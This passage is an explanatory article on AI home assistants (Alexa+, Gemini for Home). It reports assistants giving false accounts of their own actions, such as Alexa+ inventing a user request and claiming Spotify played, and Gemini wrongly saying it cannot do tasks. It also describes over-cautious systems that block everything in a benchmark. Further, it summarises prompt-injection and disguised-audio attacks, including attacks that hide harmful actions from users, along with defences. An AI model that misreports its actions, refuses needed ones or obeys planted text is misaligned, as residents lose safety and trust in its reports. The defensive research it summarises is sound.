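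The purchase process has two weaker points. On a device with a screen, a "Book Now" button sends Alexa+ a message stating that the user wants to buy, and Alexa+ treats the message like speech. The service's software writes that message, so a faulty or dishonest app could send it without a tap, although the confirmation would still follow. Amazon Pay, one way of connecting a service to the wallet, also lets merchants start later charges, for example after a repair or a missed reservation. These charges are useful, but they occur when the resident is no longer in the conversation. Amazon does not make the charge itself, and *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* directs customers with questions about a purchase to the company that sold it.

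## Misfires reported from homes

Households report assistants that switch on lights, describe visitors who never came or ask children strange questions. Nobody has found an attacker behind any of these incidents, so they count as misfires for now. The evidence is usually one person's account, sometimes with a screenshot or video, and a short statement from the company. There seem to be no public reports of a household harmed by a planted hotel listing, invitation or message.

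### A camera feature and a four-year-old

In late February 2026, Christine Hosterman, a mother in Texas, plugged in her Alexa device for help cooking a sweet potato. Her four-year-old daughter asked it for a silly story, then began telling her own about a princess. According to WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026), Alexa+ interrupted to say it would love to see what the girl was wearing. The girl said she had a skirt on, and Alexa asked to see it.

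Amazon said that Alexa had misunderstood a request and tried to launch Show and Tell, a feature that describes what the device's camera sees, such as a grocery item. The feature does not work with a child profile, so the camera never turned on, and Alexa said the feature was unavailable. Amazon has since changed the assistant so that it gives only that explanation when a child profile is in use.

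This account fits what Alexa said, because a feature for describing things on camera would naturally begin by asking to see something. The child profile blocked the camera, but only after Alexa had said the sentences that upset Hosterman. She objected that Alexa should not have asked a child such a question, with or without a child profile, and she was worried that the device had recognised a child at all. Amazon has not said publicly which words Alexa mistook for a request.

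WBBJ also quoted Dave Hatter, a technology expert who spent 25 years writing software. He thought an AI was unlikely to go so far off script by itself, and suspected a predator who had noticed a child using the device. The report gives no technical evidence for his suspicion. Amazon replied that its employees could not join a conversation and speak as Alexa, and that all the technical evidence pointed to a misfire. This reply doesn't rule out an outsider, but an outsider would have had to speak through Alexa and then stop exactly where Amazon's own restriction applies, so a misfire is much more likely.

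Alexa's replies probably fed the suspicion. It told Hosterman that it could not see anything, but according to The Daily Dot's *I flipped out*, it had also told her daughter that the feature "isn't quite ready for kids", which implies that it exists. Hosterman did not believe the denial, even though she had always kept the camera off, as she wrote in a comment quoted in Hindustan Times' *Mom accuses Amazon’s Alexa of asking her 4-year-old daughter*.

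She also said that the transcript had changed when she turned the device back on after complaining to Amazon. The Daily Dot reports that the new version had an extra line in which Alexa offered to look at the girl's pants. Amazon said that employees cannot edit transcripts, but that a transcript may update automatically as the conversation is finalised. Hosterman's Facebook post also mentions pants, so Alexa may have said the extra line even though it was missing from the first version. The post supports this only if she wrote it before she saw the new transcript, which is unclear from the reports.

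### Speech that was not a request

Gemini Live, a mode for free-flowing conversation, has mistaken its own voice for the user's. *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a user's video of a Nest Hub display on which Gemini invited the user to chat, picked up its own words, answered them and started listening again. The user said the loop ran for about a minute before Gemini crashed. Another user reported that Gemini heard itself confirm a timer, then set the same timer again.

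On 11 September 2026, Google confirmed that the mode was interrupting itself on some devices and said it was rolling out improvements. It has not named the cause or the devices. Drivers had seen a similar loop in cars earlier in the year, and some had blamed a Bluetooth delay, but Keverenge points out that the home cases cast doubt on that theory. A speaker that keeps its microphone on while playing a reply has to subtract its own sound from what the microphone picks up, and a failure in that step would produce this behaviour.

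In a bug reported in July 2026, Gemini replied to broadcast messages meant for other people. Google Home's Broadcast feature plays a short message on the household's other speakers. For several days, Gemini failed to broadcast one family's "Time for dinner" and instead replied "I don't eat", according to Android Authority's *Google is fixing a frustrating Gemini bug affecting Google Home Broadcasts* (2026). The user said Broadcast was the family's most-used Google Home feature. Google said it was working on a fix. Droid Life reported that in August Google changed the feature so that a person can ask to broadcast first and then give the message separately, but that report does not establish that the July bug is fixed.

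Both bugs are better documented than most misfires because Google acknowledged them. The number of affected homes remains unknown.

An assistant that keeps listening after it replies has more chances to make such mistakes. In April, Google (2026) announced an optional setting for Gemini for Home that leaves the microphone on for a few seconds after each answer, for guests as well as residents. The company said it had improved detection of household chatter not meant for Gemini, and in June it announced further improvements in ignoring background speech.

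### A light and an imaginary command

In January 2026, an Alexa+ user asked why a light had come on, and Alexa replied that the user had requested it. When the user asked for proof, Alexa said its conversation history showed a request at 8:38 pm but the request did not appear in its routine logs, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user*. TechRadar's *‘Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing’* quotes another reply, in which Alexa said it could see no recent voice commands in its activity log. Other people on Reddit described similar experiences.

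Neither article includes an explanation from Amazon. Both treat the command as an invention, but their evidence that there was no record of it is what Alexa said about its logs. Neither reports that the user checked the history in the app. A misheard sentence, the television, a forgotten schedule or another resident could have turned on the light.

The false explanation is a separate problem from the light turning on. A language model asked "why did you turn on the light?" generates an answer that fits the conversation, and lights usually come on because somebody asked. Alexa could therefore have invented the request afterwards, whatever actually switched on the light. The screenshots clearly show Alexa's contradictory answers but give little evidence of what caused the action.

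Assistants also make false statements about actions they have failed to carry out. Alexa+ told a reviewer for Fortune (2025) that Spotify was playing when it was not. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) reported that in January 2026, Gemini told a Google Home user that it could only broadcast messages and could not play white noise, then played it after some encouragement. Google's release notes from May confirm the general problem by listing a reduction in cases where Gemini wrongly claims that it cannot do something.

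### Invented people, visits and appointments

Home Brief, part of Gemini for Home, turns a day of camera footage into a short written summary. In October 2025, soon after its launch, one user's summary described somebody entering the living room, sitting in a recliner and coming back in the evening, but the user said nobody had been home for 24 hours. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need* (2025) also quotes a user whose indoor cameras misidentified passing headlights as a person moving in the room. Other users called their summaries "spot on".

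Two weeks later, Google Home users reported summaries that named people who were not there. One summary said that "Michael" had taken out the rubbish, although nobody of that name lived there and the user had done it himself. A man who lives alone received a summary that called him "Sarah" and said she had walked her dogs. Another user's summary said that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room, but David had not been there. Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) notes that nobody had verified the Michael and Sarah cases.

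Google replied that the features were still in early access and that it was investing heavily in accurate identification, which relies on Familiar Faces, its system for recognising people. Android Authority notes that this may not explain where the two names came from. A commenter suggested that the model had generated a name that suited the description. That could explain Michael and Sarah, whose activities were real, but not the person in the recliner, who was not there. The saved video could show whether the camera recorded a shadow, a pet or nothing, but the article does not describe the footage.

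Location can make the errors worse. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reports that in May 2026 an Australian user complained that Gemini kept identifying cats as raccoons, which do not live in Australia. Gemini also mistook wildlife for people, which is more serious than naming the wrong animal because it can send somebody to the door.

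Reports of invented reminders and appointments are rarer. One Google Home user said the assistant had wrongly announced that it was rubbish collection day. When the user pointed this out, the assistant denied giving the reminder and said it had no record of it, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Home acting "pretty creepy" as users report fake identities*.

The calendar cases come from phones and computers. A writer for PhoneArena found that Gemini Live reported adding events from screenshots when the calendar was empty. Gemini also reported to Android users that it had failed to set alarms and timers that were running. The Clock app had created the timer, but Gemini timed out before receiving the app's confirmation. Google called this a known issue. A user who trusted the error message would probably set a second timer.

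*Siri Invented a Calendar Event and Then Hallucinated a Helpful Suggestion*, on Pixel Envy, describes a restaurant reservation that appeared in Apple's Calendar app as a Siri suggestion. The writer had only looked at the restaurant on a booking website, and suspects that Siri mistook this for a booking. The devices were running beta software. Google's help page *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. Even so, there seems to be no public report of Alexa+ or Gemini for Home reading out an appointment that did not exist.

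### Older cases

Home assistants misfired before they used language models. In January 2017, a San Diego morning show covered a six-year-old in Texas who had reportedly ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Echo. The presenter repeated the girl's request on air. Fortune (2017) reported, citing local news, that viewers complained that their own devices had made purchases. An account in the AI Incident Database makes the stronger claim that Amazon shipped dollhouses to viewers.

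Snopes, a fact-checking site, could not confirm that the broadcast caused any viewer's speaker to order a dollhouse. Amazon told Snopes that customers had to say "yes" to a separate question to complete a voice purchase, and Snopes found the same in its own tests on two devices. The original story is also uncertain, because in the log that the girl's mother showed reporters, Alexa replied to the girl's request that it could not find an answer. The broadcast may well have activated many speakers, but the reported wave of dollhouse orders is probably a myth.

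The leak in Portland, Oregon, the following year is much better established, because Amazon confirmed it. An Echo recorded a couple talking about hardwood floors and sent the audio to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. According to the company's explanation in CBS News' *Amazon*, Alexa misinterpreted the background conversation four times. It mistook speech for its wake word, then for a request to send a message. When it asked aloud who should receive the message, it mistook the conversation for a name from the contact list. When it asked whether the name was right, it mistook the conversation for the answer "right".

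Amazon called this chain of events unlikely. But ordinary conversation had been mistaken for the answer to a confirmation question, and Amazon's explanation leaves it unclear whether anyone in the house heard the question. The family had an Amazon device in every room to control heating, lights and security, so the same error with a different command could have affected those systems.

In 2021, Alexa told a 10-year-old girl to put a penny in an electrical outlet, which could have killed her. Locks on purchases, doors or cameras would not have protected her, because the danger came entirely from the spoken answer. Williams, in *Entertaining As Alexa Is, Coloring Books Are Way Less Dangerous*, cites a report that Amazon had fixed the error.

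### When a misfire becomes a security problem

The Portland case breached the family's privacy just as a successful attack would have, because a private conversation reached someone who should not have had it. If the contact who received it had not warned the family, they might never have known.

False alarms do damage more slowly, as households stop believing the warnings. During a burglary, a household would want a camera summary that describes a stranger in the living room, but in the recliner case, commenters joked that the house was haunted. If a camera falsely reports an intruder once a month and a real one comes once in 20 years, the household would get about 240 false reports for every true one. Few people would still drive home to check, so an attacker would have little need to disable the camera.

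The same reasoning applies to odd speech and unexplained lights. A resident who has watched an assistant talk to itself, invent a visitor and blame the user for a lamp has good reason to dismiss the next oddity. Attacks such as Yair's can look like similar glitches.

Since May 2026, Google has let households start automations from what Gemini recognises on camera, such as a raccoon near the bin or a named person getting out of a car. A false description can now operate a device, when previously it could only mislead whoever read it. The harm depends on which device the household chose.

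The self-listening bug could also give a stranger's words the trust meant for the user, because defences tend to be designed to place more trust in the user's speech than in the text of a message. If an assistant with this bug read out a stranger's message and mistook its own voice for the user's, it could take the message as a spoken request. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this on Gemini Live, but Esposito and colleagues did get an Echo to obey commands from its own loudspeaker, so the possibility deserves testing.

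### Why owners struggle to tell a misfire from an attack

The employee who received the Portland family's recording thought somebody had hacked their device, and an experienced programmer suspected a predator in the Texas incident. The behaviour looked deliberate both times, but Amazon attributed it to misunderstood speech. Language models make accidents harder to tell from attacks, because even their mistakes are fluent, relevant-sounding sentences that seem intentional.

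*Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning* (2024) proposes that residents watch for signs that network monitoring would miss, such as a speaker making unexpected sounds or a light switching on and off. Misfires produce the same signs. In June 2026, a family reported that Alexa made breathing and guttural noises while counting with their children, and that they reproduced the problem several times. Alexa attributed the noises to sounds in the room, according to Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* (2026). The noises recurred with the same task, which suggests faulty speech generation, but an instruction planted in the assistant's memory could also take effect repeatedly.

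Studies in other settings suggest that people can miss real attacks and also suspect attacks that didn't happen. For *Just stop doing everything for now!* (2025), researchers attacked pairs of people working together in mixed reality, in which a headset adds virtual objects to the real room. Participants blamed the application, the network, their partner or their own hand movements, and one believed that none of the sessions had involved an attack. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), by contrast, some participants took any unusual reading on a chart or gauge as a sign of an attack. A more careful participant realised that changing the temperature too often could also affect the gauge, so she could never be sure whether she or an attacker had caused a reading. Neither study tested home assistants, but owners of these devices have even less information, often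 just a sentence they heard once.

### What activity logs can settle

Suppose a light comes on and nobody at home remembers asking for it. The table lists what a complete set of records should contain in each case.

| Cause | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| The television, or the assistant's own voice | A recording of that sound just before the light came on |
| A guest, a child or a person outside | A recording of that person's voice |
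| A schedule or a tap in an app | An entry in the lighting app and no voice request |
| A planted instruction | A question about messages or events beforehand, and hostile text in what the assistant retrieved |
| An error by the model | No request for the light, and no hostile text in the context |

Amazon says customers can listen to what Alexa heard and read their earlier chats in its privacy dashboard. That should often be enough to tell whether a television, a guest or a child triggered the assistant. Telling a planted instruction from a model error is much harder, because the owner would need to see all the text the model was given when the assistant operated the light, including text it never read aloud. The owner can search the calendar and inbox for strange entries, but finding none doesn't rule out a planted instruction, which may have been deleted since or may have entered the assistant's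 memory weeks earlier.

*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) notes that user logs typically omit activation errors, such as waking by mistake. To capture these errors, the researchers placed a recorder beside each Echo and set it to start when the speaker's light turned blue. An empty voice history therefore does not prove that the speaker was never activated, although a command that reached a lamp should leave more of a trace than a brief accidental activation.

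Opening the command history is more reliable than asking the assistant about it. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue asked Alexa+ where to find a list of past commands and got directions to buttons that did not exist. When Pogue complained to Amazon about other failures, its engineers, with permission, reviewed his entire Alexa+ history. Amazon can evidently investigate such incidents in detail, but its customers mostly have to accept the result.

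Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023) showed in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?* that a fuller record is feasible. They modified Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant, to log how it interpreted each request, which skill it started, what personal data the skill sent to which outside service, and what came back. Software linked these entries into an audit trail, so a user could ask aloud which services had received personal data and get an answer from it. They conclude that makers of commercial assistants choose not to include this feature, since the technology and open standards already exist.

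For an assistant built on a language model, the trail would also have to include the text in the model's context before each action. Besides cost, one obstacle is that Amazon cannot force skill developers to keep records on their own servers. Another is that the trail would be full of private information, so a shared speaker should not read it to whoever asks.

Huynh and colleagues also suggest learning a household's habits from the record. If a garage door normally opens at eight in the morning and six in the evening, a request to open it at night could trigger a notice. The notice would reach the owner while the door was still open, though it would not show whether the cause was a misfire or an attack.

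### What the reports leave out

Press and forum reports cannot show how common misfires are without a count of the requests that went well. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* deliberately collects strange cases, including a speaker that answered a question about the time by suggesting that the user donate all of their blood. TechRadar's *Is your Amazon Echo haunted?* included the noises during the children's counting, although Android Authority had found no widespread complaints about them.

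Repeated news coverage can also make one incident look like several. Hindustan Times, The Daily Dot and NDTV all covered the four-year-old's conversation, but they relied on the same account from the mother and the same statements from Amazon. The two articles about the Alexa+ light draw on a single Reddit thread.

In Pogue's review, Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right and handled the calendar flawlessly. But many of the tasks came from Amazon's list of things to try, which showcases new features, and a fault in one linked Spotify account caused several music requests to fail. Amazon said the review did not reflect most customers' experience and that it had begun fixing some of the bugs.

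The study with recorders better reflects ordinary use, though it covers the older Alexa. Researchers put 15 Echo Dots in older adults' homes for four weeks each and examined 2,552 exchanges. About a quarter of these, 632, contained an error. In 204 of those 632, Alexa transcribed the words correctly but misjudged what the person wanted. It woke by mistake 15 times, an average of once per device, far less often than in the laboratory tests with television dialogue.

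The participants reacted to only six of the 15 mistaken activations and to about one in seven of the errors that Alexa made after hearing them correctly. If people rarely remark on mistakes at home, only a tiny share of those mistakes can reach a forum or a newspaper.

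## Benchmarks and tests of defences

Most misfires in homes go uncounted, but researchers can count every misfire in a benchmark because they decide in advance what the assistant should do. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a small benchmark that tests whether an AI system can tell a real command from speech, sound or on-screen text that merely resembles one. Two of the researchers acted out scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television, and recorded 17 clips. In seven, somebody is talking, but not to the assistant. Three contain a command from a television or another screen. Four concern health alarms, including a real fall and a yoga pose that looks like one. One shows occupants who want different things, and the last two contain a genuine command.

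### Two error rates

For each clip, the system under test considers one possible action, such as switching off a light or raising an emergency alert. It can carry out the action, block it or ask the user. Acting is right in 3 clips and wrong in the other 14, and the researchers score the two groups separately:

unsafe-execution rate = clips in which the system acts but should not ÷ 14

safe-completion rate = clips in which the system acts and should ÷ 3

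Asking the user counts as not acting in both rates.

A single overall score would be misleading. A program that blocks everything is right in 14 of 17 clips (82% accuracy) and has an unsafe-execution rate of zero. But its safe-completion rate is also zero, and one of the three actions it misses is the alert for the real fall. A program that always acts would raise that alert, but its unsafe-execution rate would be 100% and it would be right in only 3 of 17 clips (18% accuracy).

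| System | Wrong actions (of 14) | Needed actions completed (of 3) | Correct decisions (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Rule-based detectors | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Vision model, short prompt | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Vision model with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Vision model with a transcript of the sound | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Model that takes in sound and video | 0 or 1, depending on the prompt | 0 | 1 to 3 |
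| Three votes by one model | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| A judge choosing between two models | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The rule-based detectors react to a wake word, a body posture or words on a screen. Zhang and colleagues wrote down what a conventional detector would do in each clip instead of running real ones. Every scene contains something a simple rule would react to. Real detectors also miss cues, so they would probably complete fewer of the needed actions than the table suggests.

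The single models mostly failed in the opposite way, by refusing to act. Giving the vision model a transcript made it less safe, which the researchers attribute to errors in the transcript. The model that took in sound and video asked the user about nearly everything, which looks cautious, but its decision changed in 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers ran one version of this test five times.

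Using several models or roles helped little, and all of these systems missed the fall. The three specialists separately considered who was being spoken to, whether the action was safe and whether anyone had authorised it. They voted to block all 51 times, so their system, which had the highest accuracy, behaved exactly like the program that always blocks. Only the judge completed any needed action, although the paper's text states that no model-based system did.

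The researchers suggest combining detectors with a vision model. If someone who knew the right answers chose between their outputs for each clip, the combination would get 16 of 17 correct (94%). But choosing the same way between "always act" and "always block" would get all 17, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well either component works. A more practical suggestion is to let a motion sensor or radar detect possible falls and use the model to filter out false alarms, though the researchers have not built such a system.

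Seventeen clips are too few to estimate error rates precisely. A system that acted wrongly in 19% of such scenes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of handling 14 of them without a mistake. The researchers also wrote, performed and labelled the scenes themselves. They tested openly available models, not Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, and the main one needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a smart speaker has. The pilot is most useful for its scoring method, because an assistant that does nothing will score well on any test that rewards only caution.

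### Impossible commands and complicated homes

An assistant can also act wrongly when it hears a request correctly but the request can't be carried out, for example if someone asks it to adjust an air purifier in a storeroom that has none. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on such commands in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. The correct response was an error message. A model that picked another device instead would change something nobody had asked it to change.

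OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly rejected 79% of impossible commands for a single device. Its success rate was 0% when one request contained several commands, all of them impossible. Four worked examples in the prompt raised this rate to 62%.

The zero is less damning than it sounds, because the model had to reject every part of a request to succeed. Li and colleagues also report an F1 score, which gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the model's actions that were correct, with recall R, the share of the correct actions that the model produced:

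F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If a resident asks for three things and the model does two of them and nothing else, precision is 1, recall is ⅔ and F1 is 0.8, but the success rate is zero. On the requests where GPT-4o's success rate was 0%, its F1 score was 55%, so it identified many of the impossible parts. About a third of its errors across the benchmark involved the format of the answer. In one example, the only error was a pair of quotation marks around the name of a setting, which the software in a real product might accept.

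Newer models are much better at handling requests that mix possible and impossible commands. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) sampled 250 such requests for *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 86% without worked examples, whereas GPT-4o had scored 28% on the same category without examples and 79% with them. The prompts and samples differed, so the comparison is approximate. On a separate set of 25 household failures, such as power cuts and services going offline, no model in any configuration averaged above 49%.

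*SMH-Bench* (2026) covers 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. For commands that operate devices, the model must also leave unrelated devices unchanged, so the score reflects some unintended actions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85% of all tasks but only 64% of those that involved scheduling an automation. Mistakes in automations are especially troublesome because they can recur every day, including when nobody is home.

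### Tests with an attacker

None of these three benchmarks includes anyone trying to mislead the assistant. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, with an attacker who plays a disguised spoken command while the user is talking. It tests 11 models that process sound directly, using ten types of disguise and eight kinds of task, including smart-home control. The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average, ranging from 27% against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% against Gemini 3 Pro.

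Flash-Lite's low figure is partly due to its frequent failure to follow instructions, whether from the user or an attacker. When there was no attack, it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. All the tools in this test were simulated, and Liu and colleagues caution that a real product might not have executed the same actions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with a $40,000 prize fund, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The settings included home automation, shopping, finance and programming. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in the final reply. Hiding the action is relevant to voice assistants because their users normally hear only the reply, although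 a resident might well notice a physical effect such as a window opening.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, which made attacks easier than they would be without that information. But the rates also include poorly made attempts, which lowers them. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

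The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models can therefore be harder to attack but still vulnerable. By late 2026, all of these models had newer successors.

The result also depends on how the runs are judged. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models without added defences. On average, an AI judge classed 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a set of fixed rules classed 15.4% as compromised. Such percentages can help to compare models within one test, but they cannot show whether a speaker is safer than a text assistant, because the contest counted every attempt by its participants while other benchmarks ran attacks prepared in advance.

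### Where each defence interrupts an attack

For an attack to reach a household device, outside text must enter the model's context, the model must treat it as an instruction and call a tool, and ordinary software must carry out the call. Each defence works at one or more of these stages.

| Defence | What it interrupts | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Hostile text reaching the model, or a suspicious action going ahead | It can block genuine messages and miss attacks that sound ordinary |
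| Adversarial training | The model treating outside text as an instruction | Unfamiliar attacks may still work |
| Link filtering | Private data leaving in a web address | Data can leave by another route |
| Confirmation | The tool call taking effect | The user must understand the question, and frequent questions are tiresome |
| Limits on further tools | A new action after the assistant reads outside text | Some legitimate follow-up requests fail |
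| Separate planner | Outside text adding steps to the plan | Outside text can still alter the answer the user hears |

Some content classifiers check the retrieved text and the model's response for signs that the model followed instructions in the text. Others compare only the user's request with the proposed action. If the user asked about appointments and the proposed action is to open a window, the mismatch is obvious even if the planted text sounds harmless.

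Nassi and colleagues propose a similar comparison that runs the request twice, once with the outside data and once without it. If the results differ, the assistant asks the user to confirm. This should catch a calendar entry that causes the assistant to operate a boiler, but it would also interrupt a request to play the song named in a friend's text. Running every request twice would add cost or delay.

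They also recommend simple checks that do not use machine learning, such as searching an agent's output for offensive words. This is one of the few defences against abusive speech, which an assistant can produce without using a dangerous tool. For actions, they suggest a countdown with a cancel button, a notice afterwards and a way to reverse the action. They exclude the countdown from their estimate of how much defences reduce the risk, because it relies on the user to spot the attack. Reversing an action works well for a lamp, but closing a window remotely helps less if a burglar is already inside.

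### What Google measured

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of several of these defences on Gemini. The researchers gave the model a conversation containing a fictional user's private data, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained a planted instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the model made a tool call that would send the correct data to the attacker.

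Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of three automated attack methods worked on more than 70% of test cases in every scenario. Finding an effective attack cost less than $10.

The researchers then tried eight defences, including classifiers, marking outside text as untrusted and having another model paraphrase it. Defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, and in this study adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. One of the most effective defences was a warning after the outside text not to reveal private information, but a similar instruction placed before the text helped much less.

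Google added adversarial training for Gemini 2.5. Its researchers generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses in which the model ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on these pairs. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. The table shows how often the most successful of the three attack methods worked when adapted to the model being tested.

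| Scenario | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, with the warning | 10.8% | 6.2% |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain the difference. Across all three methods and both scenarios, attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Training was much more effective against old attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. In a separate set of prompts using tools absent from the training data, these attacks worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

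These tests used the Flash models, the faster versions of Gemini, without the other safeguards in Google's products. They measured data theft, so they do not measure how often an attack would have opened a window. The 6.2% is still encouraging, because the warning and the training worked better together than either did alone.

Google reports no noticeable loss of general ability from the training. Shi and colleagues support this with Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other leading models. Comparing the same model with and without the training would have provided stronger evidence.

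A model warned not to disclose private information could refuse a legitimate request, such as sending the user's home address to a plumber. Filters can also raise false alarms. Google set one filter, which looks for improbable sequences of words, to flag 1% of harmless text. At that rate, a household that received 50 harmless messages a day would have one wrongly flagged about every two days. The best attack still succeeded against this filter more than 90% of the time.

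Liu and colleagues measured the same trade-off for sound. Their defence separates overlapping sounds into tracks, compares the voices and transcribes the second track. It blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful speech. This cut the success rate of one near-ultrasonic attack from 71% to 2%, but cut that of an attack modelled on DolphinAttack only from 82% to 34%.

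False alarms depended heavily on background noise. The defence wrongly blocked none of 200 ordinary requests with station noise, 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. A family dinner probably sounds more like the meeting room than the station. The defence is also less reliable if an attacker replays or convincingly clones the user's voice.

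### Keeping outside text away from the planner

The defences so far mostly try to recognise an attack. Another approach restricts what outside text can influence, whether or not anyone recognises it as hostile. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH presented in 2025, treats the language model as a component that may fail and keeps untrusted content away from the part that plans tool calls.

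Suppose a user asks the assistant to play the song that Jeff texted about. In a design of this kind, the planner sees only the user's words and fixes a plan to find Jeff's message, extract the song title and play that song. Another model, with no access to tools, reads the message and returns a title, which ordinary software passes to the music player. Jeff's message can influence which song plays, but it cannot add a step to the plan, such as unlocking the front door.

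*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that such designs should not make an email assistant less useful for most tasks if its plans can be rich and flexible enough. But the model that reads the message remains vulnerable. If it drafts a reply, an attacker may be able to alter the draft or put private data into it. In a home, the design could stop a planted text from unlocking the door, but the speaker might still read out a false message asking the resident to unlock it.

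A simpler design lets the model read outside text, then withdraws its dangerous tools. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence and gives a computer-checked proof of what it achieves. The proof compares an assistant with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys outside text. The assistant is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn no more through injection than from the reference version.

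This definition allows for information the user wants to share. Suppose an assistant sends its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who obtains this information through a planted instruction gains nothing extra, because an ordinary meeting request would have got the same reply. If the attacker also obtains a password reset code this way, the assistant fails the test.

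Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure if the fence withdraws all the tools an injection could use, does so no later than the first reading of outside text, and never restores them. The proof assumes that each injection makes only one tool call and that when the model follows an injection does not depend on the secrets. Google's early restriction on Gemini did not meet the third condition because it ended after one turn, and Rehberger's planted instruction took effect after that.

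A fence also limits what the assistant can do. If it withdraws the tool for sending messages, the assistant can no longer reply to an email it has read. In a home, a strict fence would prevent the assistant from turning off the living room lights after a resident had asked about the day's appointments. A household might accept a looser fence that keeps lights and music available but withdraws locks, windows and purchases. Planted text could still switch the lights, but most people would probably tolerate that. Dongol notes that a system that denies every call is trivially secure by this definition, so developers have to test separately whether it still completes its tasks. The program in PromptShield Home that always blocks has the same flaw.

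The theorem covers leaks of information, but not attacks that make the assistant act without leaking anything. It also does not cover assistants whose model chooses each call as it goes along. A fence that removed access to the lock would still prevent the model from unlocking the door, but the proof does not guarantee that a particular home assistant is secure.

Dongol also shows that if a user approves the use of a messaging tool, an injected call can use up that approval to send private data. If the approval covers only an exact message, the injected call can send nothing else. In a home, this is a reason for the assistant to ask whether to unlock the back door now, rather than for general permission to use the lock. Exact approval alone would not have fixed the spoken confirmation that Yair exploited, because his victim did not notice the question.

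### Can training be enough?

Shi and colleagues helped to train Gemini against prompt injection, but they agree with what they describe as the academic consensus that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. They want safeguards at every layer of the system. Researchers still disagree about how much a designer may rely on a well-trained model when deciding what it can control.

Training models to resist prompt injection makes a measurable difference and, according to Google, has little downside for users. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its general ability. In the contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. A resistant model also protects against harmful speech, which restrictions on access to devices and data cannot prevent.

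David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more pessimistic in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they do not inherently separate instructions from data, and advises designers to limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

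David C endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation has no right to open the window, so an assistant that has read the invitation should not be able to open it either. Household members complicate the rule. A partner may be allowed to unlock the door, so an assistant that has read a message from the partner's hacked account would still be able to unlock it.

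Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez applied the same principle when they connected an agent to Home Assistant. They gave it a temporary access token that the owner could revoke, and no access to the operating system or network settings. When they asked it to reach restricted areas, it tried the tools it had and failed. They kept critical devices out of the test home. The designers ran this small check themselves, but the restrictions did not depend on the model recognising a bad request.

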